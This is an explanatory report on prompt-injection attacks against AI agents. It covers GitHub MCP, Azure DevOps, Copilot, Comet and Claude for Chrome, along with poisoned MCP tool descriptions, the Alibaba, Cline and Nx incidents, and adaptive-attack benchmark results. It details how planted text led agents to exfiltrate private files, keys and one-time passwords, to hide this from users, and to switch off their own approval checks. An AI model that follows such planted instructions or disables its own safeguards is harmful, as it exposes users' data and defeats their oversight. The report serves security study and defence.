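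A GitHub code repository is either public or private. If it's public, anyone with an account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrated an attack that requires only a GitHub account. The researchers set up a test user with a public repository and several private ones. They then filed an issue on the public repository with instructions for any agent that read it. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop and connected to GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

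heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the demonstration used no bug in the server. The server worked with the user's account, and the account had access to the private repositories. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing the server, and that any agent using it was exposed, whichever model it ran on.

Invariant Labs advised users to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule for its own security product that limits each session to one repository, which would have stopped the attack when the agent moved from the game to a private project. Invariant Labs plays down the rule's drawback. A developer who keeps a program and a library it depends on in separate repositories couldn't ask the agent to update both in one session.

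In August 2025, GitHub added a check for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This blocks the most damaging kind of leak, but the check would probably have missed the salary in the researchers' pull request, because a salary doesn't look like a password or key.

A similar attack appeared in July 2026 in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for storing code, building software and keeping project documents. Rankiteo's short summary, *Microsoft*, describes how the security firm Manifold Security put instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. Browsers don't display such comments, so a human reviewer doesn't see the instructions, but Microsoft's MCP server passes the full text to the agent. When a developer asked an agent to review the pull request, the instructions could make it copy confidential wiki pages from a restricted project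 into a comment that the attacker could read.

The attacker had to be able to create a pull request in one project, which in a private company usually means an insider, a contractor or somebody with a stolen account. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, notes that the agent acts with the developer's permissions, so the attacker can reach projects that their own account can't open. The agent could also approve the attacker's pull request and start automated jobs in an unrelated project, such as one for payments. The Azure attack could therefore be more harmful than the GitHub one, because bad code could enter a company's software with a trusted developer's approval. The attack was a demonstration by researchers, and Rankiteo reports that Microsoft's security team acknowledged the finding.

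### An agent that changed its own permissions

Johann Rehberger noticed that GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change files in the open project without asking the user. One of those files contains the project's settings, which include an experimental option that approves every tool call automatically.

In the attack described in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. The agent follows the instruction and switches on an option that stops the editor from asking for confirmation. The agent can then run any command on the developer's computer.

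Rehberger's first demonstration opened the calculator, a customary, harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs. A later one downloaded malware and connected the computer to a remote server that could control it. The attacker could then take any file the developer could open, without going through the model. Rehberger also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters, which worked several times but was much less reliable, and models often refused.

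Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, fixed it in August. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw the day after publication.

Rehberger told Microsoft that besides editing the settings file, the agent could change a file of automated tasks or add malicious MCP servers. He also warned that when developers run several agents in one project, one agent could loosen another's restrictions. In November 2025, a researcher said in a post collected by Intruder that they had found a way around Microsoft's fix and that Microsoft had released another fix, tracked as CVE-2025-64660.

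### A Reddit comment that took over an account

In July 2025, Brave's researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, passed part of a web page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. An attacker could therefore give Comet instructions by posting a comment on someone else's site.

Chaikin and Sahib hid their instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. A user opened the discussion and clicked the button to summarise the page. Comet's assistant read the hidden comment, went to the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then used that email to request a login through a variant spelling of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a separate site where the user was not logged in. Perplexity emailed a one-time password. The assistant opened the user's Gmail, read the password and posted it with the email address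 in a reply to the Reddit comment.

With both, the attacker could take over the Perplexity account without the user doing anything after clicking the button. A one-time password protects an account only if an attacker can't read the owner's mail, and the assistant could read it because the mailbox was open in the same browser. The assistant sent the data out in an ordinary Reddit reply, so a check for suspicious web addresses would not have helped.

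Perplexity released a fix within two days of the report on 25 July, but Chaikin and Sahib found it incomplete the next day. A further fix appeared to work when they tested it on 13 August, but after publishing the details on 20 August, they found that Comet was still not fully protected against this kind of attack. They reported no victims. By October, they could also get instructions into Comet through screenshots.

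Brave, a rival of Perplexity, was building a similar assistant at the time, but its researchers did not present the flaw as unique to Comet. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says Brave's later disclosures showed that the whole industry was at risk. Sahib also says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

Brave recommended keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. An assistant summarising a Reddit discussion does not need access to the user's email. Removing that access would have stopped this attack even if the model had tried to follow the instructions in the comment.

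### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on websites where the user is logged in. Unlike Brave's attacks, the attacks on Claude for Chrome required a second, malicious extension in the victim's browser, with permission to run scripts on Anthropic's site, claude.ai.

In April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai and couldn't distinguish Anthropic's scripts from those added by another extension. A malicious extension could therefore send Claude any prompt. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic restricted such messages to nine fixed tasks, including separate tasks for reading the user's Gmail, their latest Google Doc and its comments, and their calendar.

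Manifold found a gap in the restriction. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude for Chrome started one of the nine tasks when it detected a click on a particular button. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check. Another extension could create the button, choose a task and forge the click with six lines of code.

By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran at once. Manifold rated the severity 7.7 out of 10 with approval and 9.6 without. The higher score calls for some caution because the nine prompts are Anthropic's own. An attacker could make Claude read the user's mail but could not add an instruction to send it anywhere, so the attacker would need another step to collect the data. The tasks could still cause unwanted actions. TechRadar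 describes a task that searches Gmail for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. Manifold suggested a one-line fix that would reject forged clicks. On 7 July it found the faulty code unchanged after eight further releases, which The Hacker News confirmed by unpacking the current version. Anthropic had not patched the flaw by 14 July. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic's earlier restriction limited the requests an extension could make, but not who could make them.

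Claude in Chrome left beta in August 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). In September, the security firm Forever Security demonstrated that one malicious extension could hijack the AI features in five products: Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each product accepts commands from one trusted web page, and the malicious extension inserted its own code into that page. The extension needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. In Comet, the hijacked agent could read any file on the computer. Google and Microsoft had already fixed their versions, and the flaws in those two products received CVEs, but the flaws in the other three did not. The researchers had not seen anyone use these attacks against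 real people.

### Instructions inside a tool's description

Before an agent can use a tool, its model needs a description of what the tool does and what information to supply. An MCP server provides a written description of each of its tools, and the agent's software adds these descriptions to the model's context. Whoever runs the server writes them, so an outsider can put text in the context before the agent opens any email or web page.

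Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, describes tool poisoning, in which a malicious server's tool descriptions contain instructions for the model. The user has agreed to connect the server, perhaps because it offers something useful. The researchers built such a server with a tool that added two numbers, and connected it to the coding agent Cursor. In the tool's description, they added a third input, a side note, and instructed the model to fill it with the contents of two files: a settings file that often contains credentials for other services, and a private key for logging in to remote computers. They also instructed the model to hide this from the user behind an explanation of arithmetic.

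Cursor's model followed the instructions in the description and sent both files to the server. Cursor requested approval before running the tool, but its confirmation box showed a simplified version of the request that omitted the key, so even a user who read everything on the screen could have approved the theft.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to both a trusted server for sending email and the malicious one. In the description of the malicious server's tool for adding numbers, they claimed that all mail had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email someone, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, because that tool's description was already in the context when the agent called the trusted one. Apart from the recipient's address, the logged call looked like routine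 use of an approved email tool.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, by rawveg, describes another Invariant Labs demonstration, in which a tool offered a random fact each day. Once connected, the server changed the tool's description to redirect a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's phone number.

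The researchers recommended that software show users the full descriptions and pin them. To pin a description, the software stores a short code calculated from the approved text and checks it before each use, so that changing even one word causes a mismatch. Pinning protects against malicious changes made later, but not against malicious instructions already in the first description. Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for both problems. The company sells agent security, and its experiments used its own servers and test data, with no real victims.

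In July 2026, Microsoft warned that an attacker could change the text guiding an agent without changing the tool's name or public summary, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*. Companies were advised to list the servers they use, approve publishers individually and switch off settings that allow every server.

### Faulty code and permitted functions

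Researchers staged all six attacks. The cases differ in what the attacker needed and in whether a programmer could point to a mistake.

| Case | Attacker's starting access | Conventional fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | Any GitHub account | None | No complete fix in the server; GitHub now checks for credentials |
| Azure DevOps | Ability to write a pull request | None needed; hidden comments help | Microsoft acknowledged the report |
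| GitHub Copilot | Text that the agent will read | Agent could turn off its own approval checks | August 2025, with a further fix by November |
| Comet | Ability to post a comment | Login quirk helped; design was the main weakness | Several attempts, incomplete in August 2025 |
| Claude for Chrome | Malicious extension with access to claude.ai | No check for forged clicks | None by 14 July 2026 |
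| Poisoned descriptions | A server the user has connected | None needed; Cursor's box hid the stolen data | Pinning and scanning, if the user's software offers them |

The flaws in Copilot and Claude for Chrome involved ordinary programming mistakes. Engineers can write a test for each flaw, checking that a forged click does nothing or that an agent cannot change its approval settings without permission. A correct fix passes its test whatever the model does. Microsoft's fix removed the easiest way for an attacker who had misled the model to take control of the computer.

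GitHub's server has no equivalent mistake to correct. A user might ask an agent to read an issue, open a private repository or write a pull request, and the server carried out each of these actions correctly. The harm came from the order of the calls and from whose words had prompted them. Blocking any one of the three actions would break the product for honest users, and distinguishing the theft from legitimate work would require knowing what the user wanted.

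It's also unclear who should fix the problem. GitHub supplied the server, Anthropic supplied the app and the model, and the user connected them and decided which repositories the agent could open. A commenter discussing *GitHub MCP Exploited* on Cursor's user forum agreed that the problem was in the design rather than a bug, and noted that it applied equally to connectors for email, calendars and customer records. That may be right, but a company that tracks security problems by looking for bugs in particular products could easily fail to record this one.

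Some attacks combine a software flaw with functions the agent is allowed to use. In the attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, the assistant used its normal ability to read mail and post replies, and a quirk in how the browser handled web addresses let it request a fresh login. Perplexity could fix that quirk and the assistant could still follow a stranger's instructions to read the user's email.

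### Intended behaviour and the user's responsibility

Vendors sometimes reply that an agent is working as designed and that the user must supervise it. This is reasonable in the GitHub case, because Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default and a user could have refused to let the agent open a private repository. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers can avoid the attack by checking the agent's actions, although the researchers suspect many choose "always allow". GitHub's Michael Stepankin, quoted by The Stack, wrote of Copilot that "we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model".

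Anthropic closed a second report from Manifold on similar grounds. Claude for Chrome's side panel would skip all approvals if its web address contained a particular setting. Anthropic replied that only the extension could create such an address, and that it did so only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. Manifold accepted that no outsider could exploit this yet, but warned that an attacker who found one more bug could combine it with the forged click to make Claude read mail without any approval. Manifold proposed always starting the panel in the mode that asks for approval.

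The argument about responsibility depends on users being able to see what they are approving. Cursor's users couldn't, because the confirmation box hid the private key. Copilot's users had left their confirmations on, and the agent switched them off. In Claude for Chrome, users who chose "Act without asking" had agreed to let Claude carry out their own requests without pausing, but not requests from another extension.

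Users also struggle to keep supervising an agent even when the relevant information is visible. An agent reviewing open issues might make dozens of harmless calls before a harmful one, and most testers in the Anthropic study that Willison reported failed to refuse even a clearly dangerous command.

Willison also doubts that a vendor should release such a product and rely on supervision. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on an early version of Claude for Chrome from 23.6% to 11.2% when it worked autonomously. Willison (2025), in *26th August 2025*, called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. That preview is now more than a year old, but the objection applies to any rate above zero when an attacker can try repeatedly.

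The same dispute extends to MCP itself. According to rawveg, the security firm OX Security reported in April 2026 what it considered a basic flaw in the protocol, and Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour was intentional. That reply addresses whether the behaviour was a programming mistake, but not whether the design is safe to connect to untrusted text.

A risk that one person accepts can fall on someone else. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) described an attack through Claude Dispatch, a feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. A malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on any computer signed in to the same Claude account. If an employee signed in to a personal account on a work laptop, an extension in their browser at home could reach the employer's source code, even though the employer had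 never installed the extension or approved anything. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says that Claude Code and Claude Cowork are still designed to let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

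## Attacks and attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers staged the attacks on Copilot, Comet and GitHub's connector, using their own accounts and test data. But scammers, pranksters and at least one large company have also tried to give instructions to other people's AI agents. In two other cases involving agents, attackers stole real credentials.

The evidence for these events varies, as the invoice attack shows. If the building firm's security staff found the stranger's invoice on the mail server, they would know only that somebody had planted an instruction. A log of the assistant opening it would show an attempt on a real agent. They would need further evidence to confirm a theft, such as the payroll file turning up for sale. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records EchoLeak as demonstrated, not realized, because nobody documented harm to a customer,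 even though a paper about it has "real-world exploit" in its title.

| Event | Best public evidence | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on web pages, 2025–26 | Instructions found in the open | None |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages, December 2026 | Attempt on a real agent | None |
| Cline package, February 2026 | Data taken | A publishing credential; unwanted software on users' machines |
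| Nx package, August 2025 | Data taken | Developers' passwords, keys and other secrets |

### Instructions hidden in web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive adds two to three billion pages a month, and Google looked at blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to discard false matches. Google found many false matches in research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection.

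The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, helpful guidance for agents, and efforts to improve a site's search ranking. Only some were malicious. A shop that hides a note for agents uses much the same technique as a thief, so the number of injections on the web is a poor measure of crime.

Some of the malicious pages contained instructions for agents to delete every file on the user's machine. Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, thought this unlikely to work. It mostly found individuals running experiments or pranks, without the advanced methods in recent research. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that percentage doesn't show how many pages there were. An archive of saved pages also can't show whether any agent read them.

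Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied malicious pages in its own monitoring data and counted 22 techniques for writing and hiding injected instructions. It rates an attack's severity by what the attacker wanted: low for adding a recipe to the AI's answer, medium for making a recruiter's system favour a candidate, high for promoting a scam, and critical for deleting a database or revealing a company's contact list.

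Unit 42 rates pages by the attacker's intent because it can seldom see which techniques succeed, so a page can receive the top rating even if no agent would obey its instructions. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "weaponizing" web injection, while Google saw mostly amateurs behind similar destructive commands. The two findings are compatible because an attacker can intend serious harm without being skilled.

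The best example of an attack for profit is a page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained hidden text, meant for any AI system reviewing the advertisement, which falsely claimed that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts in one such page. Some were in zero-size type, some were positioned off the screen, and some were in encoded text that a script decoded only after the page had loaded. The scammer had labelled the methods in the page's code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in use.

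The same page contained a script that drew the instruction as a picture, which some software could read with text recognition. This is the closest any of these events came to multimodal injection, but there is no evidence that a model read the picture. The Alibaba, Cline and Nx cases all used written text.

Help Net Security also describes a search by the security company Forcepoint, published in the same week as Google's. Forcepoint's system flagged phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". This kind of search mostly finds people who use familiar wording, and it would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which mentioned neither AI nor Copilot. Google's impression that few attackers are skilled may therefore partly result from its search method.

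In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that professional criminals were developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. The developers presumably expect to profit from these tools, but that is much weaker evidence that the attacks work than an actual victim would be.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to its customers' agents

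The strongest evidence of an attempt on a real agent comes from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider that admitted sending the instructions. Its customers can manage their servers and databases with a command-line tool. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer had been using the tool through an AI agent for about an hour when requests for ordinary information began to fail, and some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text written for the agent.

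The text was framed as a security check that the agent had to pass. It contained requests for the computer's login name, the email address the developer used for code changes, the public network address, and the location of the project's code. It also included questions about the agent's name, model, task, tools and instructions. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, the message also contained a threat to refuse further requests and an offer to unlock access in return for the information.

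The developer sent nothing. He repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain, so an outsider had probably not altered the reply in transit. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact identifier of the official tool. These tests were all run on one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

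Alibaba said on 2 December that frequent calls through an agent had triggered one of its anti-abuse measures, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the agent's environment. It said it would use the information only for security, and that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and would stop sending countermeasures as prompts. This account doesn't explain why a single request was enough to trigger the prompt. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had complied, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any data.

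Alibaba may not be the only source of such messages. According to Cornelißen, the security researcher James Kettle had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's requests failed. Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a target in a private bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two cases.

Whether this was an attack is debatable. Alibaba had a legitimate interest in detecting abuse, and websites often test suspected bots before letting them in. But users normally see those tests and can refuse them. Alibaba addressed its request to the agent and asked for information from the customer's own files, none of which it needed to answer a query about a database. It also had a way to recognise agents without reading anyone's instructions. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes a setting that marks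 each request as coming from an agent, for troubleshooting and statistics. An abuser could leave that setting off, so it isn't a full substitute.

Alibaba tried to obtain information that the customer had not agreed to share. Pustozerova and colleagues count failed attempts as attacks, so this was an attack by their standard if it covers people who believe they are defending themselves. "Attempted exfiltration by prompt injection" is a better description because it covers what Alibaba did without assuming malice. "Policy breach" fits less well because it requires a rule that Alibaba broke, such as a term in the customer's contract, and Alibaba presented the message as an application of its own security policy.

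The motive makes little difference to the customer's defence. The prompt told the agent to send its answer to an address on Alibaba's own domain. The tool needs that domain to work, so a list of approved domains would not have stopped the data from leaving.

### How an issue title exposed Cline's releases

In February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token for Cline, a coding agent. The token is a secret code that Cline's makers use to publish new versions of its command-line tool on npm, a public registry from which programmers install software packages.

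The weakness dated from 21 December 2025, when Cline began using Claude to read and answer new issues on its public GitHub repository. The software put each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that an attacker could use the title to instruct Claude to install a package before continuing. The package then ran the attacker's code, which Claude had no chance to inspect. Khan tried this only on a copy of the repository, where Claude complied in every test.

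The job that ran Claude could not publish anything, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, causing GitHub to delete the genuine files, and then put altered ones in their place. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker's code would run with access to the publishing tokens.

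Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January and followed up three times but got no answer from its security staff. He made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes but then deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

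On 17 February an unknown person used the remaining token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous release, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own machines. Cline replaced the package about eight hours later. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package repeatedly.

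The damage was small. Cline says nobody took users' data. Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and installing it did not start its background service. The damage could have been much worse, because the same route exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extension, which had 5 million installs, but Cline had replaced those tokens correctly on 9 February.

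The token theft and the unwanted installations are certain, and prompt injection very likely played a part. Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, nearly four weeks after Khan's first report. Its title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package. The account that opened the issue had a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation, and within minutes it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan separately noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched traces left by a cache-poisoning tool that Khan himself had published.

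Nobody has produced a record of the token being exfiltrated. Bargury could not recover the script that the planted package downloaded, and Khan wrote that the intruder's entry point was unclear, though the issue-reading job was the most obvious one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is appropriately hedged, describing an actor who "reportedly exploited" prompt injection.

Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. A day earlier, the same account had tried to exploit a different flaw in a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, and the package that the Cline attack apparently led to was harmless. Even if he is right, the attack was more than a demonstration, because Cline's users had not agreed to take part. Khan's research helped the intruder. Khan had tested his attack in a public copy of Cline's repository, and the title of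 the real issue closely followed the one in his test.

### Malware that gave orders to its victims' agents

In August 2025 attackers compromised Nx, a software build tool with about 4 million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). As in the Cline attack, they started with a piece of text on GitHub, stole an npm token and published altered packages. But the Nx attackers used AI agents to search machines they had already reached, whereas Cline's agent probably let the intruder in.

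BeyondMachines reports that the attackers got in through a pull request with a specially written title. One of the project's automated jobs treated part of the title as a command, so the attack didn't require a model to read it. This is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection and just as fixable. Snyk says Claude Code probably wrote the change that introduced the flaw on 21 August. Three days later, the attackers altered a job so that it sent the publishing token to their server.

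The malicious packages appeared late on 26 August and stayed up for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity. When a developer installed one, a script looked for secrets such as cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and npm and GitHub tokens. It also checked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to list sensitive files, with requests for approval switched off. The malware then copied what it had collected to public GitHub repositories. On 28 and 29 August an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

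Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. How much the tools added is less clear, because JFrog describes the use of agents as an attempt, and the malware could read files on the machine without them. An agent can recognise an oddly named password file that a fixed search might miss, but the confirmed theft doesn't show how often that happened.

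The Nx malware also falls outside Willison's test for prompt injection, because no application combined an outsider's text with a trusted prompt. The malware ran under the developer's account and prompted the agent as the developer would. An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have followed the malware's instructions. Anthropic later took the view, in the case of MemoryTrap, that a script running as the user is fully trusted. Under that view, Claude had no basis for refusing the instructions.

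The victims therefore needed different defenses. Cline could have stopped its intruder by not letting Claude run commands while reading issues submitted by strangers, and it has since removed the job that had Claude read them. An Nx user could have limited the damage by blocking packages from running scripts when installed, or by keeping valuable keys off the machine. Approval prompts would have helped only if the malware could not turn them off.

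## How often injection succeeds and what defences change

The Cline and Nx cases show that attackers can use other people's agents for their own purposes, but not how often attempts succeed, because nobody counted the failures. Researchers estimate the success rate by attacking agents that hold invented data. Their results range from under 1% to over 90%, sometimes for the same model, and much of the difference comes from the test attacker's skill and persistence.

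### Security and usefulness

A useful test has to check whether the assistant completes the user's task as well as the attacker's. An assistant that refused to open attachments would never leak the payroll, but it also couldn't process invoices.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does both. It gives an agent simulated tools and invented data in four settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. It includes 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. The researchers paired each task with every attacker goal written for the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and nine goals make 144 security cases. The four settings together have 629. The attacker's text arrives in the result of a tool call. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that this resembles real work more closely than a single question-and-answer test does.

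*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of usefulness alongside the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the same share when the data contains an injection. If the bookkeeper's assistant stops work when it notices the planted line, the attack fails but the invoice isn't processed, so both the attack success rate and utility under attack fall.

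A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't very capable. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, completed only 39 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. An agent that often fails to find the right file for its user will often fail to find it for an attacker too.

### What a single attempt leaves out

Many published rates give the chance that one attempt succeeds, but an attacker can usually send a second email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

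1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate of each attempt. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Suppose an attack never works on half of all tasks and works 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has succeeded on about 87% of the vulnerable tasks and none of the others, or 43% overall. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

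Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, show the first effect. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was working through a graphical interface without safeguards. The formula would give 86% after ten attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which matches 11 scenarios out of 14, so every attempt apparently failed in the other three.

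An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If all the recipients use the same assistant with the same settings, the attempts are far from independent. The email may fail or succeed in almost every inbox, and an average success rate hides the possibility that it succeeds in nearly all of them.

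### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches what the agent does, rewrites the injection and tries again. In one common method, a separate language model proposes several rewordings, another scores how close each came to working, and the search continues from the best ones. Researchers also call an attacker adaptive if the attacker knows which defence is in place. In a demanding test, the attacker knows the defence and can also revise the injection after each attempt.

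*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included special training, filters and carefully worded prompts. The research team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the original evaluations, which used fixed tests, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%. They used automated search and trained attacking models, and also ran a contest for human attackers, who beat every defence they faced.

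The paper by Nasr and colleagues changed what counts as evidence for a defence. *AutoPI* (2026) treats robustness as something only an adaptive attack can measure. It cites the paper's 90% result and another study in which adaptive attackers who could see the model's internal values got past each of eight defences more than half the time. Anthropic also cites the paper when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

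Even an adaptive test is less informative when its attacker is weak. Developers often train an attacking model by rewarding it for each success. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that this fails against the strongest models, because an attacker that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Training against an easier model doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting attacks still fail on the harder one. The paper instead trains the attacker against progressively tougher targets.

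Other attack systems carry over tactics instead. In *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an attacker developed a library of strategies on some models and then used it on new ones, with about ten queries for each AgentDojo case. The attack succeeded 87% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53% against GPT-5.1 and 40% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, but an attacker targeting a bookkeeper could easily send ten emails.

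*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also lists people among the effective attackers of leading models, so a low attack success rate in tests that use only automated attacks may understate the risk.

### Results for current models

The best comparison across companies comes from Gray Swan, an AI security firm that runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's US counterpart and several model developers to build a benchmark from those contests. The current version has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making payments.

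Gray Swan ran the tests, and Anthropic published the results on 1 September 2026. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. These results are close to what the formula predicts because successes were rare and attempts were few. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, while the others ran in their publicly available form, possibly with extra protection.

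Anthropic has a large lead on this benchmark, but the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and new ones can change a model's score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. After Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the 2.0% rate rose to 4.8%.

For the adaptive tests in the table, Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker for coding and computer use, and professional testers wrote the browser attacks. The percentages are the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All the models could reason before acting.

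| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no injection safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
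| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

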